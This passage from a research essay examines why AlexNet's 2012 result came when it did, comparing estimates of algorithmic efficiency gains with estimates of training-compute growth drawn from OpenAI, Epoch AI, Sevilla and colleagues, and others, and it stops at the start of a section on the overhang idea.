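The 44-fold figure depends on how long AlexNet trained. After 62 of its 90 passes, the copy of AlexNet had reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy, and the remaining passes added only 0.3 points. If Krizhevsky had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain, which corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months.

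Their target of 79.1% was also a little easier to reach than AlexNet's 2012 result. A single AlexNet was right on 81.8% of the validation images, partly because Krizhevsky averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image. A network at 79.1% would still have beaten the Tokyo entry by about five percentage points, so the target is high enough to be useful for the question of timing.

The learning rate schedule made a large difference. Under the standard schedule, which cuts the rate tenfold after 30 passes, many of the newer networks reached the target on the 31st pass. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They left AlexNet on its original schedule, so part of the 44-fold gain comes from a change that Krizhevsky could have made in 2012 with a few lines of code, if he had known about it.

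Hernandez and Brown credit most of the rest to sparser connections between neurons, batch normalization, residual connections, automated searches for good designs, and choosing a network of the right size for the target. Batch normalization alone let a network match the accuracy of Inception, a Google design, with 14 times fewer operations. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a more suitable size made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. These attributions are rough, because Hernandez and Brown did few ablations and relied mainly on what each network's designers had credited.

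### What the saving would have meant on older machines

Dividing AlexNet's training compute by 44 gives

$$\frac{4.7\times10^{17}}{44}\approx 1.1\times10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

With the methods of 2019, Krizhevsky's two GPUs could have matched AlexNet's result in about three hours. Hardware 32 times slower, which the two-year rule places in 2002, would have taken about four days. In theory, those methods could therefore have produced the result a decade earlier.

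However, the two-year rule overestimates what researchers could get from machines before 2007, so the next table uses the speeds calculated earlier from real training runs and, for 2002, from processor prices.

| Hardware | Time with AlexNet's methods | Time with 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | about 23,000 years | about 500 years |
| 200 MHz processor, 1998 | about 1,300 years | about 30 years |
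| Ordinary processor, 2002 | about 9 years | about 75 days |
| Two graphics cards, 2005 | more than 5 years | about 44 days |
| Two graphics cards, 2009 | 8–21 days | 4–12 hours |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 5–6 days | about 3 hours |

These figures ignore memory limits and assume that the later networks would have used the old chips as fully as the networks that actually ran on them. On those assumptions, someone in 2005 who knew the methods of 2019 could have finished a run in six or seven weeks, and someone very patient might have managed it in 2002. In the 1990s, even a 44-fold saving would have been far too small, so the lack of compute is enough to explain why no AlexNet appeared in that decade.

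Labeled photographs would have been a tighter limit than compute. EfficientNet made fewer passes through the images, but it still needed the same 1.28 million, and a dataset of that size was probably not possible before about 2006. With the methods of 2019, success could therefore have come about six years earlier than it did, rather than ten. Barz and colleagues matched AlexNet with a twelfth of the images, but they used four times its compute, and nobody has shown that the savings in data and compute can be combined.

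### Why nobody had those methods earlier

The main objection to this calculation is that nobody in 2005 could have known the methods of 2019. Researchers found them by running many experiments on fast chips, usually with ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute for the final training run, excluding earlier failed designs. They note that automated design searches, such as the one behind EfficientNet, widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the compute used to develop the network.

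Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two families of open language models, Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He added up the compute behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train AlexNet 85 times. Those behind AdamW used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train AlexNet about 37 times. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year.

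Barnett himself concludes that limits on compute would not slow the search for better methods very much. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A quarter took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. But a cap that looks strict in 2025 would have been generous before 2012. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much as training AlexNet. If research on neural networks for photographs needed even a small fraction of GPT-2's compute, university groups in 2005 could not have done it.

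However, the compute used in published experiments is a poor guide to the minimum a discovery requires. The published figures are too low because they leave out failed attempts, but researchers with plenty of compute also use more than they need. Barnett points out that researchers with less would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. A less optimistic review by a University of Chicago group, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

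Some of the 44-fold gain could have come earlier, since neither a smoother learning rate schedule nor matching a network's size to its target depends on a modern discovery. But it would have been difficult in 2005 to find out that these choices were worth a factor of two or more, because each comparison would have taken weeks.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, proposed a broader reason why the methods of a period cannot be separated from its machines. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her most prominent example of an idea that this held back is the deep neural network. She writes that most of the components existed by 1989, but researchers did not widely accept deep networks as promising until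 decades later, largely because the hardware was incompatible with them.

Her argument concerns the kind of computation as well as the amount. An ordinary processor can carry out any sequence of instructions, but it gets its data through a single channel to memory. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large matrices, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Engineers built parallel machines and neural network chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but several of the machines suited logic programming better than neural networks, and the chips had too few buyers to pay for new versions. Special hardware was also a poor investment because general-purpose processors were improving steadily and might soon overtake it. Graphics cards avoided this problem because video games had already created a market for them.

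Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which were designed for handling logic and were awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that rule-based AI was popular partly because it suited these languages.

Hooker compares such breakthroughs to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, because both need everything to go right. The comparison implies that every ingredient was necessary, but it doesn't identify which one arrived last. Suitable GPUs were on sale by 2009, so the hardware lottery does not explain the last three years before AlexNet.

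*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) uses AlexNet as an example of a benefit of the hardware lottery, since research sped up once it concentrated on an approach that ran well on GPUs. But ideas that run badly on GPUs may get too little attention. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an attempt to correct some faults of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs.

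Available hardware also shaped the methods behind the 44-fold gain. According to a passage that Hernandez and Brown quote, GoogLeNet's designers wanted the benefits of sparse connections in a form that could still use hardware built for dense matrices. A network designed that way may lose some of its advantage on a 2002 processor, so the times in the table above are probably too optimistic, though it is hard to say by how much. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to determine whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and the same difficulty applies to what researchers would have invented without GPUs.

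### Splitting progress between compute and methods

Other researchers have used statistics to divide the improvement on ImageNet between computation and methods. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) drew on 1,058 papers covering five tasks. On ImageNet, differences in the computation per image explained 43% of the variation in performance among the networks. Adding a steady trend over time, as a stand-in for better methods, explained another 12%. Three years of that trend improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation, so the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 11 months.

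These percentages describe differences between networks, so they are not shares of the credit for progress. If every network in a sample used the same compute, compute would explain none of the differences between them, even if no network could work without it. The time trend is also hard to separate from compute, since both rose together. Thompson and colleagues suggest that better methods may require more compute.

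A simulation helps explain why deep learning needs so much compute. In it, 10 of 1,000 possible factors determined an outcome. A model that included exactly the right 10 factors needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, which penalizes unnecessary complexity, reduced that to 175. A model built on expert knowledge, with nine right factors and one wrong one, did well on little data but then stopped improving, much as hand-designed image features did. Regularization reduced the computation much less than the data, because the flexible model still had to consider all 1,000 factors. So a method can replace data without replacing compute, as dropout did in AlexNet.

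Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to assign actual shares. They used 124 ImageNet networks and modeled top-1 accuracy as

$$P=\sigma(C)\,\sigma(D),\qquad C=\alpha_1+\alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012)+\alpha_{\text{comp}}\log(\text{compute}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $D$ has the same form as $C$ but with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the two terms multiply, plenty of compute cannot fully make up for a shortage of data, or the reverse. The ratio of $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ to $\alpha_{\text{comp}}$ gives the amount of extra compute that one year of better methods is worth.

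To divide the credit for an improvement among the year, the compute and the data, they changed these one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the contribution of each. This average is called the factor's Shapley value.

| Improvement | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
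| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |

Across all of Erdil and Besiroglu's comparisons, better methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement, with the larger shares in the years just after AlexNet. Most of the benefit came from using compute more efficiently. They found no clear sign that better methods had reduced the need for labeled images.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, which is faster than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the two estimates are compatible. They attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to add little, but it may never reach a hard enough target, and then methods seem to explain everything. In Erdil and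 Besiroglu's model, the halving time was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% but less than a month for 88%. Hernandez and Brown found less sensitivity to the target when they checked, with a halving time of 17 months at ResNet-50's level of accuracy.

The model does not support extending the table's trend backward to conclude that methods mattered even more before 2012. It assumes a constant rate of improvement, its data begin with AlexNet, and the years before AlexNet included a jump in usable computing speed that had no equivalent afterward.

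### Methods that pay off only at scale

A single number such as 44 suggests that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small network as in a large one. Suppose that, apart from a part that no model can remove, the error of an old method falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and that of a new one as $bC^{-\beta}$. If the new method matches the old one with $C/f$ units of compute, then

$$aC^{-\alpha}=b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

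The saving $f$ is constant when the exponents are equal. If $\beta$ is larger, the saving grows with compute, and the new method may look worse than the old one in a small test.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how far better methods replace compute in language models. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed later methods from a small Transformer one at a time and could account for a gain of less than 10-fold. Multiplying the individual savings together gave a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the older standard network for text, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the savings overlapped.

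The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the trend suggests about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on the general trend for notable models, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. They attributed 88% of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a single such method pulls further ahead of the old one as compute grows, which can be mistaken in the statistics for a steady stream of new inventions.

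Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but the evidence thin, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions concern models trained with more than 10,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that nobody has studied how to scale up LSTMs nearly as carefully as Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

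If some methods work better at scale, slow machines delay their use and also make their value harder to notice. The digit experiments are consistent with this, since ReLUs alone made no real difference to the 1989 network and a miniature vision Transformer did worse than a convolutional network. But this effect was probably not universal. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, changes of activation function, normalization and optimizer saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Switching to ReLUs is also a change of activation function, so a researcher with a moderately deep network might have discovered their value without anything as large as AlexNet.

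### How far the later measurements apply before 2012

Several of the estimates agree better than their authors' disputes suggest. The table converts each one to a halving time.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet, trend over time | up to about 2020 | 11 months |
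| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, statistical model | from 2012 | 9 months |
| Gundlach | Language models at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 18 months |
| Gundlach | A small language model, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 17 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 9 months |

The fifth row comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The last row is the 700-fold reduction reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Estimates for language models in general are far more uncertain. Epoch AI's review found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the estimates themselves differ by a factor of ten.

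None of these rates applies directly to the years before 2012. All the measurements start with AlexNet or later, so they leave out AlexNet's own advantage over earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown think that this advantage was large, and that efficiency may often improve faster before a new ability first appears than after. But far more people and money went into the field once AlexNet had succeeded. Private investment in AI startups alone rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which probably sped up the search for better methods. The first effect would make progress before 2012 faster than the measured rates and the second would make it slower, and no data show which effect was larger. The results for language models are even less applicable, because they are dominated by the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which has no counterpart in the image networks of the 2000s.

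Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods have tended to favor large scales perhaps because researchers were scaling up compute at the time, and that a fixed supply of compute might have led to different methods. If chips had stopped improving in 2005, vision researchers might have put more effort into saving computation and found methods that nobody has needed because chips kept improving.

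Hernandez and Brown considered testing what people can discover without knowing the answer. They would have recruited talented physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning, kept recent results from them, and watched what they came up with. They decided the experiment would be too expensive.

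## Compute trends and how 2012 became their starting point

Like Hernandez and Brown's efficiency measurements, the best-known chart of how much computation AI systems use starts with AlexNet. Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei made the chart at OpenAI two years before those measurements, and it showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 on. Later studies cover many more systems and find that growth accelerated sometime between 2010 and 2012, but to a slower rate than the chart showed. They are good evidence that researchers began using far more computation around then, but not that computation produced AlexNet's result.

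### OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plots 15 systems, from AlexNet in September 2012 to two game-playing programs from DeepMind in late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

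That increase and the 3.4-month doubling time are two ways of giving the same result:

$$\log_2 300{,}000\approx 18.2,\qquad 18.2\times 3.4\approx 62\ \text{months}.$$

Training compute doubled about 18 times in just over five years. OpenAI noted that doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. An earlier version of the page, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold increase.

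OpenAI said it started its chart in 2012 because, before then, "it was uncommon to use GPUs for ML" (machine learning), which made results like those on the chart hard to achieve. The page lists the years before 2012 as the first of four eras, but the original chart included no systems from that era. The starting point was therefore a judgment about hardware that readers could not check against earlier data.

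The judgment was roughly right. Most researchers did not use GPUs before 2012, although groups at Stanford, in Bonn and in Switzerland had been training large networks on them since 2009 or 2010. But the judgment rests on the assumption that GPUs were what had been missing, which is part of what an explanation of 2012 has to establish.

### More chips and longer runs

OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and less to better chips. Readers can check this against OpenAI's sample calculations, some of which appear below.

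| System | Year | Chips | Peak speed of each, in trillion FLOP/s | Days | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's network | 2013 | 1 | 1.54 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 2014 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2015 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 42 |
| Xception (images) | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

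From AlexNet to Xception, the increase breaks down into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run:

$$\frac{60}{2}\times\frac{8.5}{1.58}\times\frac{30}{5.5}\approx 30\times5.4\times5.5\approx 880.$$

On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips contributed half of this growth, and faster chips and longer runs contributed about a quarter each. Buying more chips and training for a month could therefore have produced three-quarters of the increase without any progress in hardware, provided the software could use that many chips at once. Software was an obstacle at first. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few groups had the means to train on more.

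The last row of the table is not comparable with the first. Neural Architecture Search is a Google method in which a program designs networks by trial and error, and OpenAI's operation count includes all 12,800 networks trained during the search. Each one took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third as much as AlexNet's final run. AlexNet's point on the chart covers only that run and leaves out Krizhevsky's year of tuning, which could have used up to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the operation count, Google's search used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet's final run, but perhaps only 60 times as much as Krizhevsky's whole project. Part of the chart's rise therefore comes from comparing a whole search with a single run.

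### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019, Ilya Sutskever and three other OpenAI researchers extended the analysis back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems. These included the perceptron (an early neural network), the backgammon program TD-Gammon, LeCun's LeNet-5, and the network that Cireşan's group used to set its 2010 digit-recognition record.

OpenAI wrote that the combined data showed "two distinct eras". From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, and from about 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months. The periods of enthusiasm and disappointment described in most histories of AI had little visible effect on how much compute learning systems used. OpenAI thought the trend probably reflected both the amount of compute available and researchers' willingness to spend money on larger experiments, but considered the data too weak for a strong conclusion.

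The addendum gave the 2012 starting point some support because the chart now had data from before and after that year. But ten systems in 53 years averages only about one every five years, and OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of ten in the older estimates. Data this sparse can show that growth sped up at some point around 2010, but not whether it happened in 2009 or 2012.

### The three-eras study

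In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues assembled a much larger record of 123 systems published from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. For systems from 2020 onward, which were too recent to have collected many citations, the researchers relied on their own judgment.

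They estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run. After removing a few systems that used unusually little compute for their time, they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute $C$:

$$\log_{10} C=a+b\times\text{year},\qquad \text{doubling time in months}=\frac{12\,\log_{10}2}{b}.$$

To see how uncertain the slopes were, they refitted each line 1,000 times on random resamples of the systems, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one-half and two.

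"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) divides the history of training compute into three eras. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law. After that it doubled about every six months. In late 2015 a separate group of very large systems appeared, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest.

### The case for 2010

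Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the start of the deep learning era, while noting that 2012 was the more common choice. Their argument takes the features that made AlexNet seem new and finds earlier systems that had them:

- **Size and depth.** The Stanford group's networks of 2009 had up to 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. The Swiss digit networks of 2010 had up to nine hidden layers, two more than AlexNet.
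- **GPU training.** The examples include the work of Steinkraus's and Chellapilla's groups in 2005 and 2006, and a 2008 project that trained support vector machines on graphics cards.
- **Record results.** Besides the Swiss digit records, a 2010 language model by Mikolov and colleagues beat all its competitors on a test drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Swiss laboratory's convolutional networks also won a traffic sign recognition contest against teams using traditional methods.
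- **Speech recognition.** Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. By early 2012, four leading speech laboratories agreed that deep networks would bring major advances.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The GPU work of 2005 and 2006 sped up training by a factor of four at most, so it shows that people had the idea of training on GPUs but not that they had much more computation. The 2010 digit record beat the previous one by four test images out of 10,000. The 2001 face detector that Sevilla and colleagues list among the large early models was a cascade of simple classifiers, not a deep neural network.

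The speech results are much stronger, because the gains were large and came on several tasks. The traffic sign contest is also a good precedent for AlexNet, and the Swiss networks entered in it took surprisingly little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of AlexNet's training compute. Deep networks were already winning on some tasks before 2012, but that is still the year AlexNet won on a thousand categories of photographs and most vision researchers changed their minds about deep networks.

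### Starting in 2010 or 2012

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their lines with each starting year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and "all" means everything except the low-compute outliers.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2010–2022, all | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022, all | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.7 |

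Moving the start of the later trend from 2010 to 2012 changes its doubling time by a tenth of a month, because the move affects only seven of the 98 systems, all at one end of a trend line that rises by more than seven orders of magnitude. The earlier slope also barely changes, because those seven systems are only a small group at the end of a 60-year series.

So we can't choose between the two dates from the growth rates, but the heights of the lines provide a little evidence. With a break in 2010, the earlier line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one begins at about 1 × 10¹⁵, five times as high. With a break in 2012, the earlier line ends at about 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one begins at about 1 × 10¹⁷, roughly 30 times as high. The much smaller gap in 2010 favors that date. The larger gap in 2012 is probably a product of the fit, which includes the fast-growing systems of 2010 and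 2011 in a slow trend that began in 1952. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump in the underlying data, which matters for the overhang explanation.

AlexNet's training compute was not exceptional in this record. It used about nine times as much as the two largest runs that Epoch AI lists for 2010 and 2011, which used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At a doubling time of 5.6 months, two years of growth would have produced a 19-fold increase. Google's network of July 2012, which learned without labels, used slightly more compute than AlexNet.

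There may not have been a single turning point. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that the change around 2010 could be part of a smooth acceleration in growth. When it tested this on systems released after 2010, a smoothly accelerating curve fit better than steady exponential growth in only 24% of random resamples. But the test did not cover the period before 2010, when most of the change took place.

### What does change the slope

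The end date matters far more than the start date. Lyzhov (2021) added seven later systems to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled almost as soon as OpenAI described it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the 3.4-month doubling trend had continued over the 31 months between them, the largest run would have used about 600 times as much. Lyzhov put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at more than two years.

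Sevilla and colleagues then reanalyzed the period OpenAI had studied, using about twice as many systems. The table gives doubling times in months. The figures for very large systems start in late 2015, when the first such systems appeared.

| Period | All systems | Ordinary systems | Very large systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (2012–2017) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| AlphaZero to early 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
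| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

For the period OpenAI studied, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Their overall estimate is therefore longer because their data end later, not because they include more systems.

In the first column, growth is faster in each half than over the whole period because the trend lines for the two halves do not meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, pulled up by the AlphaGo programs, and the second begins at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. That drop makes a single line through the whole period flatter. Among ordinary systems, the drop is only about fivefold.

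Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or OpenAI had mixed two trends, with a few heavily funded projects splitting off from the rest in 2015. They preferred the second explanation because ordinary systems kept growing at nearly the same rate before and after 2017, and because companies had started to spend on a much larger scale. AlphaGo Zero, for example, cost $35 million by one rough estimate.

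The evidence for two trends is not very strong. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. Moving the threshold made little difference to the slopes, but they said they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI, whose database grew out of this study, now uses a simpler rule and calls a system a frontier model if it was among the ten largest training runs when it was released.

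Individual estimates can matter as much as the choice of period. OpenAI's chart implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times less. The difference may depend on whether the total includes the millions of practice games the program played, which used most of its compute. With AlexNet and GPT-3 left as they are, the revision reverses the story:

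| Interval | With the older estimate | With Epoch AI's current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, 61 months | 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.3 months | 1,400-fold, doubling every 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, 31 months | 1.5-fold, doubling every 54 months | 480-fold, doubling every 3.5 months |

Under the older estimate, growth was very fast until 2017 and then nearly stopped, whereas under the current one it was slower at first and then sped up. Both versions are misleading because they measure growth between single systems, and AlphaGo Zero was not the largest run of its time by Epoch AI's current figures. Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The doubling time from AlexNet to that system is again 3.5 months, almost exactly what OpenAI reported.

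In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, because so much of their compute went into generating games. AlexNet's total includes no comparable compute because its training images were photographs people had taken. Compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 when the two programs were excluded, compared with a best estimate of 3.3-fold when they were included.

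### Which systems get onto the chart

OpenAI chose systems partly for their heavy use of compute, so its line describes growth among the largest users. A researcher with an ordinary budget could have seen much slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues selected for importance, which brought in many smaller systems but still favored large ones because they tend to attract more attention. They argue that adding less-cited papers evenly across all years would lower their lines without changing the slopes. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1970s, so a larger sample would probably not be even.

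The rules for including systems can also make the trend line steeper. Epoch AI now treats a system as notable if it meets any of several tests, one of which is a development cost of more than a million dollars. Hardly any academic project before 2012 could have met that test, but many later ones do, so it adds large systems almost entirely to the recent end of the chart. Epoch AI does not report how many systems qualify on cost alone, so the effect may be small.

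For the question of timing, the most serious omission from these datasets is failed experiments. A laboratory that spent months of supercomputer time on a neural network in 2003 and got a poor result would probably have published little and been cited rarely, so none of these datasets would include it. The slow growth before 2010 therefore describes the compute used in successful research, and is weaker evidence of how much compute people had tried.

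### Epoch AI's current figures

None of Epoch AI's main growth rates starts in 2012. The table includes the 2024 analysis for comparison, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Systems | Starting year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, current list | 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Frontier language models, November 2026 | 2020 | 5-fold (4–6) | 5.2 months |
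| Notable models, to May 2024 | 2010 | 4.1-fold (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at release, to May 2024 | 2010 | 5.3-fold (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |

The first row is Epoch AI's headline figure. It is at the low end of the estimate on the same page, where a regression on 428 models gives 4.7-fold growth with a range of 4.3 to 5.2. The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on November 5, 2026, and the range in that row comes from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings.

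According to the 2024 analysis, language models began with far less compute than the largest AI systems, and their compute grew faster than the rest of the field's until they caught up in about mid-2020, around the time of GPT-3. The line starts in 2020 to avoid mixing that catching up with growth at the frontier, a reason unrelated to AlexNet.

The largest run on the current list is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly a billion times AlexNet's total, or 30 doublings in a little under 13 years. The average doubling time was 5.1 months, at the fast end of the 5.0 to 6.2 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2010 to 2022. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months now looks specific to one short period and the systems at the end of it.

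### What the growth rates can explain

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Their growth rates, measured in powers of ten per year, therefore add up:

$$g_{\text{compute}}=g_{\text{spending}}+g_{\text{compute per dollar}}.$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 powers of ten a year between 2009 and 2022, or about threefold. Sevilla and colleagues' 5.6-month doubling time for training compute corresponds to 0.65 powers of ten a year. That leaves about 0.16 for cheaper computation, equivalent to compute per dollar doubling every 1.9 years. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different sets of systems, but rising budgets seem to explain about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

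Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, about what researchers would have got by spending the same amount on each generation of chips. Chips did not suddenly start to improve faster around 2010, so the simplest explanation for the faster growth in compute is that budgets had been roughly flat and then began to rise. Moving to programmable graphics cards would have given a one-time increase, but it could not have sustained the faster growth for 12 years.

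Higher spending on compute is at least as likely to be a result of deep learning's success as a cause of it. Companies bought GPUs by the hundred only after Krizhevsky and others had shown that large networks worked, and they would have had the same reason to buy them if ReLUs, dropout or ImageNet had been the decisive advance. A steep rise in compute after 2012 would follow from any of these explanations, so it does not help to choose between them.

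Growth in compute before AlexNet would be better evidence. The seven systems from 2010 and 2011 suggest that compute was already rising quickly, which gives the computation explanation some support. But the sample is very small, and among the five systems that Epoch AI lists for 2010, the largest used about 150 times as much compute as the smallest.

A chart that opens with AlexNet also makes its first point look like a turning point. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for ordinary systems released from 2016 to 2022 doubled every 5.9 months, so a chart beginning in 2016 would climb almost as steeply as one beginning in 2012. Someone who saw only the 2016 chart could conclude that the deep learning era began with the first system on it. OpenAI's original chart had no data before AlexNet, so it could not show whether the pace had changed. OpenAI's addendum and the three-eras study include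 earlier decades, and both find that it did.

Fast growth in compute also does not mean that compute was especially productive. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realized, each increase had been producing less progress than they thought. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, and that the compute available to a typical talented researcher might matter more. AlexNet, in 2012, was a student's project on hardware that an ordinary laboratory could afford, so the prices and usable speeds of graphics cards are more informative about its timing than the size of the largest training runs.

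## Whether 2012 was an overhang being released

Graphics cards that could train a network like AlexNet had been on sale since about 2009, and the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million photographs had been available since 2010. Krizhevsky and colleagues later wrote that their result "triggered an overdue paradigm shift". If the shift was overdue, the cards and photographs had been underused, and 2012 released an overhang. The rival view is that both had only just become good enough, so there was little overhang to release.

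### Where the idea comes from

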